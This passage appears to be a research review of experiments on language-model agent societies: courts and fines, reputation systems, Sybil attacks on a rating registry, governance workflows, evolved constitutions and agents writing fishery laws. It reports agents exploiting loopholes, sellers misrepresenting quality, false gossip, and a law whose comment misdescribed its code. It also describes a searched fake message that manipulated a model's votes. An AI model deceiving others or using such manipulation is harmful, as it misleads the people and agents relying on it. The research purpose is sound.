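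In a typical case, the legal minimum wage is 30 an hour and the company pays 29.5 to see how the workers react. The workers sue. A game master, another copy of the model, has already recorded the consequences of the company's action. The judge compares the facts with the statutes and can find a violation only if a statute covers the act. An enforcement module then sets the penalty, and the company goes back to paying 30. At regular intervals, a legislature reviews the disputes, especially those that no statute covered, and adds, amends or repeals laws.

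In one version of the town, the wage statute can be a weak deterrent. An employer who underpays must make up the shortfall and pay a penalty of 200% of the wages owed. By paying three full-time workers 29.5, the company saves 60 a week. If it loses in court, it repays the 60 and, assuming that "wages owed" means the shortfall, pays another 120. Under that assumption, underpaying is profitable as long as the company expects to lose less than a third of the time. The company looked for new ways to exploit the workers whenever the legislature closed a loophole.

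Wang and colleagues also removed or weakened parts of the system, with six runs of each version.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No legal system, instead of one that starts without laws and develops them | Welfare of 67.5 | Welfare of 58.8 |
| A 70% chance of reversing any ruling or law that favours the workers | 7.0 lawsuits by workers and 0.8 by the company | 3.7 by workers and 4.3 by the company |
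| A worker who sues pays 200 and counts as absent from work | Welfare of 74.7 | Welfare of 69.6 |
| Workers start out believing that the law cannot protect them | 7.0 lawsuits by workers | None |

The differences in welfare could be due to chance, because results varied a lot within each version. The increase in the company's lawsuits under corruption is much clearer, though the company's instructions also changed in that version. Workers sued about as often with high costs (5.8 times) as without them (5.5), which doesn't support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that high costs discourage workers from suing. The workers' welfare may have fallen simply because they lost money. The last row mostly shows that the agents followed their instructions, which described the courts as useless to the weak.

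### Why the results are mixed

One possible explanation is that agents misread incentives. Teo's models barely adjusted their contributions during a game, so punishment may have had little chance to change them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded only weakly to incentives, while o3-mini played closer to the payoff-maximising strategy. This suggests that punishment should work best on the reasoning models that free ride without it. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) found that agents reproduced human behaviour in social dilemmas only if they had individual personalities and could reason about what others think.

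Agents may also respond better to explicit consequences. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a larger Qwen 2.5 model thousands of personal profiles and asked whether each person would commit a crime. The model often predicted crime when told there would be no consequences, and never when told the penalty was a year or two in prison. It was predicting what people would do, though, not giving up a gain of its own.

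Poor coordination among punishers is another explanation. In Wang and colleagues' town without laws, when the workers went on strike, the company offered some of them bonuses. In seven of the eight times it tried this, at most one worker kept protesting. Hadfield and Weingast's theory predicts this weakness, since a boycott fails if the people boycotting can't count on each other. Managers and majority votes both reduce the problem, which may be why they worked better than leaving each agent to punish on its own.

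The judge may also be an unreliable model. If it convicts a share h of the guilty and a share f of the innocent, a fine of S deters an offence that gains g only if

(h − f) × S > g.

Suppose an agent gains 12 tokens by breaking a rule and the fine is 18. A judge that convicts 90% of the guilty and none of the innocent deters the offence, because the expected fine is 16.2 tokens (0.9 × 18). If the judge also convicts 30% of the innocent, an agent that obeys the rule still expects to be fined 5.4 tokens. Breaking the rule then adds only 10.8 tokens to the expected fine, which is less than the gain. Wang and colleagues imposed their judge's failures instead of measuring them, so their results show what a bad court can do but not how often a language model judges badly. Better evidence might help as much as a better judge. In Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden's mining settlement, changing what evidence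 reached the tribunal prevented most of the wrongful verdicts.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by replacing one part of the system at a time. If agents still ignore a penalty that software applies correctly every time, they are probably misreading the incentive. If cooperation rises when one agent receives the punishers' combined budget, the punishers were probably poorly coordinated. The experimenter could also count the judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of a program that applies the same statutes to the same facts.

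## Do reputation systems keep agents cooperating?

Punishing an agent usually uses up some of the punisher's resources, whereas refusing to help an agent with a bad record saves resources. A reputation system, which records how agents have behaved and shares the record, could therefore sustain cooperation without fines or a court. Reputation systems did so in several experiments, but the agents kept the same names throughout, and outsiders could not add fake reports. On a public registry without those safeguards, most reviewers appear to be fake.

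### Helping one agent so that others hear of it

Agents that meet repeatedly can return each other's favours, which is direct reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity can work even if two agents never meet again. A helps B because C will hear of it and be more willing to help A.

Suppose that helping costs c and is worth b to the recipient, and that agents help everyone except those they know to be defectors. Let q be the chance that an agent knows another's record. An agent that gives help once and receives it once gains b − c. A defector pays nothing, but only agents that don't know its record will help it, so it gains (1 − q) × b on average. Helping is the better choice when

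q > c/b.

If helping takes 2 points from the helper and gives the recipient 5, the chance that others learn what an agent did must exceed 40% for reputation to sustain cooperation. At 30%, a defector among helpers gains 3.5 points, while a helper gains 3. At 50%, the defector's gain falls to 2.5. The biologist Martin Nowak gives this condition in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), along with a similar one for direct reciprocity that uses the chance of meeting the same partner again.

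### RepuNet

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a reputation system called RepuNet and tested it on groups of 20 agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. After two agents meet, each writes a short verdict on the other, with a score from −1 to 1 (peer-reputation). Each also writes and scores a verdict on how others probably see it (self-reputation). The agents revise these verdicts after every later meeting.

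An agent that is pleased or annoyed by a meeting can gossip about it to a third agent. The listener rates the gossip's credibility based on the gossiper's reputation and how much past gossip the listener has found unreliable, then updates its opinion of the absent agent. Agents also choose their future partners. They can form a tie with another agent only after meeting it, and they can cut the tie after a bad experience or bad gossip. The language model makes all these decisions without a formula.

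The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and invested with a partner who could break their agreement about sharing the proceeds. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
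| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, RepuNet also raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut off most of the defectors.

A later paper, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), criticises RepuNet for relying on altruistic agents. In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma experiment, the instructions described ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and the other ten as self-interested. The altruists alone can't explain the 93% cooperation rate, since cooperation fell to 9% when they played without RepuNet. If all the agents played equally often, the self-interested ones must also have cooperated at least 86% of the time to produce that average. But the altruists may have got cooperation started, and a group without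 them might have failed to cooperate.

RepuNet is also weak evidence for indirect reciprocity, because removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Agents could meet the same partners again, so most of the benefit probably came from remembering which partners had behaved badly and avoiding them.

### Gossip among strangers

ALIGN, a system developed by Zhu and colleagues, gives every agent the goal of maximising its own long-term payoff. In its main test, a donation game, no pair meets twice, and only the recipient sees whether the donor gave anything. The recipient then sends the whole group a message about the donor, in its own words and in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism.

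Agents alternate between the two roles, so one that donates now gives up c and can receive b in the next round. If a payoff one round later is worth γ times as much as one now, cooperation can be an equilibrium when γ is at least c/b. Zhu and colleagues set γ at 0.99. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which one the agents will reach.

| Model | Donations without gossip | Donations with gossip |
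|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

These are large effects from an unusually clean comparison, although results for the last three models varied a lot between the five runs. Each agent had only four chances to donate, even though the game supposedly had no end. Gossip also raised welfare in an investment game and a simulated product market.

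When the game had a known last round, cooperation was no longer an equilibrium, and reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, though some chat models still donated. The reasoning models' refusal may help explain why such models contributed so little in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, where agents' labels changed every round and no agent could build a reputation.

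### Can a learner work out that gossip matters?

Language models are trained on text about reputation, and ALIGN's instructions also included information about the gossip. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that had not been trained on any text. It chooses how much to donate and what signal, between 0 and 1, to send about each donor. It is not told that 1 means good, and its only reward is its payoffs in the game.

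Such a learner has trouble working out the effects of its own actions, because a donation changes what the recipient reports, which changes how a third agent behaves several rounds later. Lin and colleagues' learner first builds a model of each other agent from that agent's public behaviour. It then uses these models to calculate how a small change in its own donations or signals would change everyone's reputations and, in turn, its own payoffs.

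In the hardest test, one partner never donated and another donated more when both its own reputation and the learner's were good. The learner therefore had to donate selectively and praise the right agent. It earned 99% of what full cooperation would have brought, while standard learning methods learned to donate almost nothing. When each pair met only once, so that only indirect reciprocity could help, the learner's earnings fell to 79% of that level. It still donated selectively, but it sent the same signal whatever the donor had done.

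A learner can therefore discover the value of a good reputation without being told what the signals mean. But this learner had a large hint, because its designers built it to trace effects through reputations. It also joined a population that already had fixed norms. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues in which simpler learners failed to develop cooperation from scratch unless the designers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra internal reward.

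### The channel and the judgments

In RepuNet and ALIGN, the designers decided how reports would travel. A RepuNet agent picks one listener for its gossip, while an ALIGN agent's message goes to the whole group. In both systems, the agents decided what deserved praise or blame. This division of work is promising because a designer can supply the channel without knowing in advance which acts will be harmful.

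A reputation system has to give agents enough information to understand its judgments. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 without saying which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Even when told which was good, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

Judgments can also conflict if agents run on different models. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, a reputation norm needs a rule for whom to help and a rule for how each act changes the actor's reputation. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) measured the second rule in several models. Almost all approved of helping an agent with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing, but they disagreed about how to judge helping or refusing an agent with a bad one.

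Suppose A refuses to help a known defector. Agents running on one model may treat the refusal as justified, while agents running on another may give A a bad reputation for it. A then saves 2 by refusing but risks losing help worth 5 later, so shunning defectors can leave A worse off. A designer who mixes models may therefore have to specify whether such refusals are justified, as well as provide the reputation channel.

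### False reports

ALIGN worked fairly well even when some agents lied about others. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that never donated, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers because they compared the gossip with their own experience. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a fixed rule for this comparison, which lets hearsay adjust an agent's first-hand judgment but not outweigh it.

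That helps only agents with first-hand experience. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) describe Cairn, a shared service where agents rate tools, data sources and one another. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an unrated agent starts at 0.5. A single worst-possible rating lowers that only to 0.458, so it takes many reports to ruin a newcomer's reputation. In simulations, agents that gave everyone else the lowest rating did almost no harm while they were a small minority, but as they approached half the population, the system classified nearly all the honest agents as bad.

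Reputation systems also had problems when agents avoided everyone with a low score. Cairn detected liars almost perfectly when agents occasionally dealt with low-rated partners. When agents avoided those partners entirely, the system got no new evidence about them, and its detection score fell from 1.00 to 0.07 (1 is perfect). A system like RepuNet, whose agents cut ties with defectors, could have the same problem. Sending a few low-risk tasks to low-rated agents would continue to provide evidence about them.

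### New names and multiple copies

An agent with a bad record can abandon its name and start again, which is known as whitewashing. In the earlier example, a defector that takes a new name every round always gets the full 5, while an honest agent gains 3. To make this unprofitable, each new name would have to reduce the defector's payoff by more than 2. The alternative is to distrust newcomers until they have earned a record, but *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) points out that this harms society because honest newcomers are distrusted too.

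One actor can also run many identities at once, which is called a Sybil attack. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such attacks in the first months of ERC-8004, a public registry on three blockchains with more than 170,000 registered agents. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner or operator, who can get around the ban by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as probable fakes if their accounts got their first money from the same source.

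| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The first two rows are estimates, because reviewers who share a source of money may still be different people. It is more certain that an attack takes few ratings, because the registry averages them. For example, an agent with four ratings that average 85 needs only two ratings of 100 to reach 90. The registry doesn't enforce a maximum rating, so a single rating of 110 would have the same effect. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, requiring proof of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each person or company behind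 the accounts instead of each account.

One person running many agents could be a serious problem for a reputation system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who traced Moltbook's 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. Even honest copies of one model are a problem if others count them as independent witnesses, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Limiting how many agents each owner can run doesn't solve this when many owners use the same model.

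Another remedy is to limit how much trust each link between participants can carry. Suppose a buyer trusts a few sellers, and the links from them to a group of fake accounts can carry 10 units of trust in total. Even a thousand fakes praising one another would still share those 10 units. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings of this kind on 66 million payments by agents. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost the equivalent of 20% of everything those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. *AgentValve* (2026) applies the same idea to payments, so that an inflated reputation cannot unlock unlimited amounts of money. Honest newcomers may again be at a disadvantage, since they have few links.

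### Too much praise

In RepuNet's energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, whereas people often gossip about bad behaviour. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the models' preferences, but 85% of the agents were joining the programme, so there may have been little to complain about. ALIGN provides better evidence of how models gossip about bad behaviour. Its chat models mostly responded to defection with neutral comments, while its reasoning models usually criticised it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found a similar difference in reviews of scientific papers. Most models gave higher ratings than human reviewers did, but GPT-5.4's ratings were mixed and sometimes lower.

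Warnings that agents do write are also harder to find than good reviews. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn with descriptions of past tasks, the right tool appeared in the top five results 72% of the time if its reviews were mostly good, but only 34% of the time if they were mostly bad. An agent should therefore look up a tool by name before using it, because a search that returns no warnings doesn't mean the tool is safe.

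Popularity scores can't replace ratings against written criteria. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate comments by 5,000 Moltbook agents against such criteria, and the ratings were unrelated to the agents' karma, the site's own score. Cairn can also produce a rating automatically after each use of a tool, with a fixed description of what each score means. This should reduce the bias towards praise, because a report no longer depends on an agent choosing to complain.

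### When buyers don't use the record

An accurate record of past behaviour has no effect if agents ignore it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets where GPT-5.1 customers relied on GPT-5.1 experts to know which treatment they needed. In some versions, customers could recognise experts who had treated them before. This had only small and inconsistent effects on honesty, because customers chose mainly by price. The reputations were private, though, so an expert who cheated one customer didn't lose the others.

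*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that public ratings alone also failed to stop GPT-4o sellers from misrepresenting the quality of their products to GPT-4o buyers. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit. If a buyer challenges the claim and it proves false, the buyer receives the deposit minus a fee for the challenge. For example, if a product advertised as high quality sells for 10 and costs 6 to make well or 2 to make badly, an honest seller earns 4 and a cheat earns 8. With a deposit of 9, a cheat who is challenged loses 1 overall.

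The deposit works even if the seller's ratings are fake, as long as the buyer can check the claim after the purchase. Customers in Erlei and Meub's market often can't, because an expert who sells an unnecessarily expensive treatment still solves the problem. Making experts liable for solving the problem brought every customer into the market, but it didn't stop the experts from overcharging.

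## Who should write the rules?

Researchers wrote the rules for most of the courts, fines and reputation systems in these experiments themselves. They have also copied rules from human history, had a program search for them, and let the agents write them, but they have almost never tried these approaches in the same experiment.

### Copying what has lasted

Rules that human communities have kept for centuries seem a good place to start. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) put six of Ostrom's eight design principles into formal logic, leaving out the right to organise and nested organisation. It tested the six on simple programs, long before language-model agents existed.

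Pitt and colleagues simulated 100 members who draw on a pool of up to 10,000 units, and 20 outsiders who may steal from it. Together, the members ask for about 4,500 units a step. The pool regains more than that in good periods, but at most 3,500 in lean ones. The institution can share out the pool by queue, in which the members at the front get all they ask for, or by ration, which limits everyone to an equal share. A queue works well only when the pool is nearly full. An institution fails if its pool runs dry or it has no members left. Each version ran 100 times, for up to 500 steps.

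When every member obeyed the rules, institutions that had only boundary rules failed after about 140 steps. When an outside body chose an allocation rule, about a fifth lasted more than twice as long. When the members voted on that rule instead, all 100 lasted to the end, and the agents used 99.5% of what the pool could have provided, compared with 39% when the outside body chose.

This result is weaker support for letting agents choose their own rules than it looks, because the members voted at every step while the outside body reconsidered only every 50 steps. Both used the same criterion, so an outside body that reconsidered at every step might have done just as well.

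The other three principles matter when members cheat. In a second experiment, half the members could take up to 20% more than their share, and some members took the wrong amount by accident. Each row of the table adds one principle to those above it.

| Rules in force | What happened to the 100 institutions | Units used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries, an allocation rule and voting | Four fifths ran dry before step 140, and the rest not long after step 300 | 765 |
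| Monitoring, with expulsion for a first offence | Very few ran dry, but they typically expelled far more than 50 members | 1,000 |
| Graduated sanctions | None ran dry, and many more members stayed | 1,537 |
| Appeals | Very few ran dry, and even more members stayed | 1,581 |

Graduated sanctions worked partly because these programs could decide to comply more after serving a penalty. Teo's language models, which barely adjusted their contributions during a game, might not respond as well.

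Monitoring also uses resources. Each check on a member takes 50 units, so checking a tenth of the 100 members at every step uses 500 units, about as much as 11 members take. Monitoring was worthwhile when half the members cheated deliberately and nobody made mistakes. All the institutions without it failed before step 160, compared with 30% of those that monitored heavily. But when all the members were honest, heavy monitoring emptied the pool before step 150 in every trial, while the same institutions without monitoring never failed.

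Pitt and colleagues found that institutions with honest members did best without monitoring, which is one of Ostrom's principles. This contradicts their conclusion that the principles are necessary and sufficient for an institution to endure. A designer can use the principles to identify which parts to consider, but not to determine how much of each a particular society needs.

### Seven governments as workflows

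Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, borrowed more literally from history, turning seven governments into ways of organising a team of language-model agents. In the version based on the central government of Tang China (618–907), for example, one agent drafts a plan, another reviews it and can send it back, and six "ministries" then carry it out in parallel.

Each team worked on 23 office tasks, such as managing a calendar, drafting emails and summarising data. The teams were organised differently but used the same software and underlying model. The table gives average scores, with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

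| Organisation | How it works | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No organisation | 31.1% | 21.7% | 63.8% |
| Qin-Han China | A chain of specialists | 79.5% | 30.2% | 65.3% |
| Soviet party-state | A chain of specialists | 61.6% | 8.7% | 63.4% |
| Mongol Empire | A longer chain of specialists | 59.3% | 67.3% | 46.3% |
| Tang China | One review, which can send work back | 88.2% | 21.6% | 27.2% |
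| United States | Five reviews, any of which can end the task | 43.0% | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| Edo Japan | Four domains working in parallel | 83.7% | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Athens | A proposal and seven voters | 68.4% | 12.9% | 57.9% |

A different organisation came first with each model. The Tang team got at least partial credit on every task with MiniMax, but with Kimi its reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without approval.

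Fei and colleagues attribute the Tang design's uneven results to such loops, which occur when a model can't satisfy its own reviewer. That explains the result with Kimi, but not the one with Gemini. With Gemini, the Tang team averaged 5.6 steps per task, slightly fewer than with MiniMax, and still scored only 27.2%.

The rankings are also less certain than the large gaps suggest. Each score comes from a single run, and one task is worth more than 4 percentage points. On a second set of 104 harder tasks, the best and worst organisations were only 8 to 12 points apart, and with every model the Tang team scored within about 2 points of a single agent.

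More importantly, these scores measure how well a team completes a task, not whether rivals cooperate. All the agents in a team want the same email drafted, and none gains if another fails. Real governments, by contrast, had to deal with officials and subjects whose interests conflicted. The Athenian voters can catch a bad plan, but the experiment doesn't test whether they could restrain an agent that wanted to exploit the others. A designer can use the results to choose a workflow, but they are hardly evidence about which government would keep five fishers from emptying a lake.

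### A search that beat two written constitutions

Instead of copying existing rules, a designer can write new ones or have a program search for them. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* compares these two approaches in a small simulated world, where two teams of three agents share a grid of 36 squares. One team has to collect 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other has to collect 120 units of stone and 30 gems for a market. On each of 40 turns, an agent can take one action, such as moving, gathering or depositing resources, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least.

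The researchers gave each run a stability score,

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C),

where P is the average share of the two projects that the teams completed, V is the share of agents alive at the end, and C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1. Since the overseer always eliminates four of the six agents, the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2/6 = 0.6. A society can therefore get the top score for stability while losing two thirds of its members.

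| Constitution | Projects completed | Agents alive | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sabotage opponents, hoard, put yourself first" | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| "Be helpful, harmless and honest" | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The search started from the constitution that recommends sabotage. In each of up to 30 rounds, a language model rewrote an existing constitution after being given its score, productivity and conflict rate, and the program tested the new version in two simulations. The program usually picked a constitution that had done well to rewrite next, but sometimes picked one at random. To keep the search from getting stuck on a mediocre idea, it also kept three separate populations of constitutions and copied the best fifth of each into another every five rounds. Three searches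 with a single population reached scores of 0.36, 0.54 and 0.26, while two with three populations reached 0.58 and 0.53, although these also tested more candidates per round.

The winning constitution has seven rules in strict order of priority. An agent that carries something its team needs should deposit it at once. It should keep its own total above the lowest teammate's, gather when it has nothing to deposit, and head for whatever the team lacks most. It should give any surplus to nearby teammates, announce a find only if the square holds at least two useful resources, and never attack or steal unless somebody attacks it first.

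Most of the improvement came from agents communicating less. Under "helpful, harmless and honest", 62% of their actions were social, mostly messages. One agent used a turn to announce that it was about to deposit wood. Under the winning rules, the social share fell below 1%. Agents who follow the same precise rules can predict one another, so they have less to discuss. Reduced communication wasn't the only improvement, though, since an earlier round of the search reached 0.517 with agents spending a quarter of their actions on communication and sharing.

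The comparison favours the search, though. "Helpful, harmless and honest" is general moral advice that wasn't written for gathering wood. Claude had one attempt, while a full search with three populations used about 180 simulations. The paper describes Claude as knowing the objective, but Claude's instructions did not contain the score formula. They also wrongly stated that an agent could carry only one resource at a time. A fairer test would let a person or a model revise a constitution after seeing results from as many simulations as the search used.

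The reported productivity of 91% is also inconsistent with the paper's description of the game. With one elimination every ten turns, the six agents have at most 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns between them. According to the paper, an agent gathers one unit per turn and the projects need 300 units, so the teams could complete no more than 60% of them. The ranking of the four constitutions may still be right, since all four faced the same game.

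Even if the figures are right, the researchers judged the constitution by the same score the search had optimised, and in the same small world. The seventh rule is even to avoid conflict in order to protect the score. "Deposit first" would not apply to the fishers, and nobody has tested whether the constitution works on a larger grid or without the overseer. The method may carry over better than the rules, because a designer could run a new search for each environment.

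### Laws that agents write as code

In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's fishery, the agents write the rules. Each month, after fishing and talking, each agent can propose one law, written as a short program. A law can change catch limits, fines, savings, the common treasury and who remains in the group. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the fishery and gives the agent that proposed it up to two chances to fix it. The agents then see a one-sentence summary and a list of immediate effects, and vote. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every month until the agents amend or repeal it.

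Rehm counts a group as a success if it lasts all 12 months and nobody starves. An agent that a law removes doesn't count as starving, so a group can succeed with one member left. The last three rows of the table show variations on the harshest version of the lake.

| Lake | Arrangement | Successful groups (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 tons | No laws | 21 (52.5%) |
| Stays at 100 tons | Agents write laws | 30 (75.0%) |
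| Shrinks to 65 tons | No laws | 2 (5.0%) |
| Shrinks to 65 tons | Agents write laws | 2 (5.0%) |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | No laws | 0 |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | Agents write laws | 1 (2.5%) |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | Laws, and agents reason at length | 11 (27.5%) |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | Laws, but one agent decides alone | 6 (15.0%) |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | Laws, and a treasury of 100 units | 11 (27.5%) |

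When fish were plentiful, self-legislation probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the rise from 21 to 30 suggests. In 12 matched pairs, only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3, only the group without them did. That difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but Rehm ran six such tests, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.211, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

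The effect of laws also differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 groups emptied every lake without laws but succeeded four times out of five with them. Mistral Small 4 groups succeeded three times without laws and once with them.

### Why the saving laws failed at the vote

The harshest lake eventually supports a catch of only 28 tons a month, which is exactly enough for four agents, but five need 35. Unless the group has savings, someone has to leave or starve. The agents understood this well enough to propose removing members, but rarely passed the proposals.

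The agents made 2,171 proposals across all three lakes, not counting the variations. They passed 35% of those that only set catch limits, 23% of those that moved resources to members in need, and 1.6% of those that would remove someone immediately, where the ballot therefore named the target.

On the harshest lake, the agents voted on 118 proposals that named victims, and 91 of these would have removed at least two members, more than the long-run arithmetic requires. In some of the published laws, the number of survivors depends on how many fish are left, so a group that waits has to remove more members. One such law would keep only two agents if the lake held 20 tons of fish.

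Self-interest explains part of the opposition to proposals that would remove agents. Agents that would be removed voted in favor only 6% of the time. But agents that would be spared voted in favor only 18% of the time, so they were usually unwilling to save themselves at the others' expense. The only group to avoid starvation under ordinary voting passed a law that removed four of its five members, including the agent that wrote it. Three of those four voted for the law. A comment in the law described a fair lottery, but the code ranked the agents by how long they had been active.

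Rehm then tested whether the form of the ballot mattered. Eight models voted on versions of one law that limits catches in a crisis and removes any agent too poor to survive. In one version, the crisis had already begun, so the ballot named the agent that would be removed. In another, the law would take effect only if the stock fell to 10 tons. Approval was 8% for the first version and 55% for the deferred one. Two thirds of those who read the deferred law's summary mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so they had not overlooked it.

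In a follow-up, adding the future victim's name to the deferred law reduced support from 54% to 15% when the victim was the voter, but only from 56% to 51% when it was someone else. Agents apparently accept a general rule about future cases more readily than a decision against a particular member. Hadfield and Weingast also list generality and prospectivity among the features that keep people willing to support a legal order.

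A designer could have agents agree on rules for a crisis before they know whom the rules will hurt. The rules still have to take effect in time. All seven groups that removed a member within the first three months avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh month or later. These numbers are small, and the groups that acted early may already have been in better shape.

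When one agent could decide without a vote, every removal law passed, but only six of 40 groups succeeded, and four of those ran on the same model, Qwen 3.5 122B. Letting the agents reason at length worked better. They passed 62% of all proposals on the harshest lake instead of 24%, and all 11 successful groups removed members.

Even when agents write their own laws, whoever writes their instructions can influence them. In another test on the harshest lake, 34% of voters accepted their own removal. The share was 91% with a note about communal duty that also promised sacrifice would be rewarded, and only 2.5% with a note telling voters to put their own survival first.

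False information can have a similar effect. A program searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve an unnecessary removal. It found a fake official correction claiming that fish were desperately scarce and that the victim had consented. Approval rose from 3 of 40 votes to 37 of 40. This was an exploratory test on one model, but it shows how much a self-governing group depends on trustworthy information about its lake.

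### What a treasury adds

An initial treasury of 100 units had as large an effect as reasoning, but it worked differently. The agents proposed far fewer removals and tried to share out the reserve instead, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. On the harshest lake, the group eventually falls 7 tons short each month, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for about 14 months, longer than the game lasts.

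The groups still needed suitable laws, because the software never paid anything out by itself. All five Qwen 3.5 Flash groups succeeded, as did three Claude Sonnet 4.5 groups and three Mistral Large 3 groups. Groups using the other five models had the same reserve available but failed every time.

One Mistral Small 4 group passed a law to help poor members but forgot to have it deduct the money from the treasury. The test missed the mistake because no member was poor at the time. Whenever somebody needed help, the software cancelled the payment because it would have created money from nothing. Testing a law only against present conditions is therefore risky, especially if the law is meant for emergencies.

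Inherited resources can matter as much as inherited rules, and experimenters need to separate their effects. Rehm compared groups with and without a treasury, but all of them could make laws. It would be useful to also test groups without laws in which each member starts with 20 units of savings, which the game already draws on automatically when a catch falls short. If those groups survived as well as the groups with a treasury, the improvement would come from the wealth and not from the agents' ability to make laws.

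### The missing experiment

These results can't be used to rank the four rule-writers, because the agents, environments and measures of success all differ. They also wrote different parts of the institution. As Pitt and colleagues explain, Ostrom distinguished operational rules, such as a catch limit, from the collective-choice rules for changing them and the constitutional rules above both. These levels resemble the economic, political and constitutional games that Powers describes.

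| Experiment | Who wrote the operational rules | Could the agents change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt and colleagues | The researchers, following Ostrom | They could choose between two allocation rules in some versions |
| Fei and colleagues | The researchers, following historical governments | No |
| *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* | People, Claude or a search program | No |
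| Rehm | The agents | Yes, by a procedure the researcher supplied |

Rehm's agents could not change their voting procedure or the program that checked their laws. The five towns in Emergence World could amend their constitution, but Akkil and colleagues gave every town this power, so we can't tell from their results whether it helped.

*Internal vs. External* comes closer to a direct comparison of constitutions that agents write through deliberation and constitutions that evolve under an outside search. The deliberating agents also receive feedback, including a summary of how their society has performed, before they propose changes. The paper covers two of the four sources of rules, leaving out rules taken from history or written by a designer.

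A full experiment would test inherited, designed, evolved and self-written rules on the same models in the same fishery. Only half the groups of each kind could amend their rules. Groups that wrote their own rules but could not amend them would write them during a trial period and then have to keep them. All eight kinds of group would need the same enforcement and starting resources. A further set of groups would have no rules.

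Some of the software already exists. For example, Wang and colleagues' simulated legal system can start with existing laws or with none, but a separate legislature, rather than the workers and the company, changes the laws.

Each author should also get the same number of practice runs, and the final tests should use lakes that none of them has seen. In some of these lakes, the growth rate of the fish could fall halfway through the test. Fixed rules might work well until then, and the power to amend them might become useful only afterwards. That power could also do harm, since a group might repeal a good limit when it becomes inconvenient.

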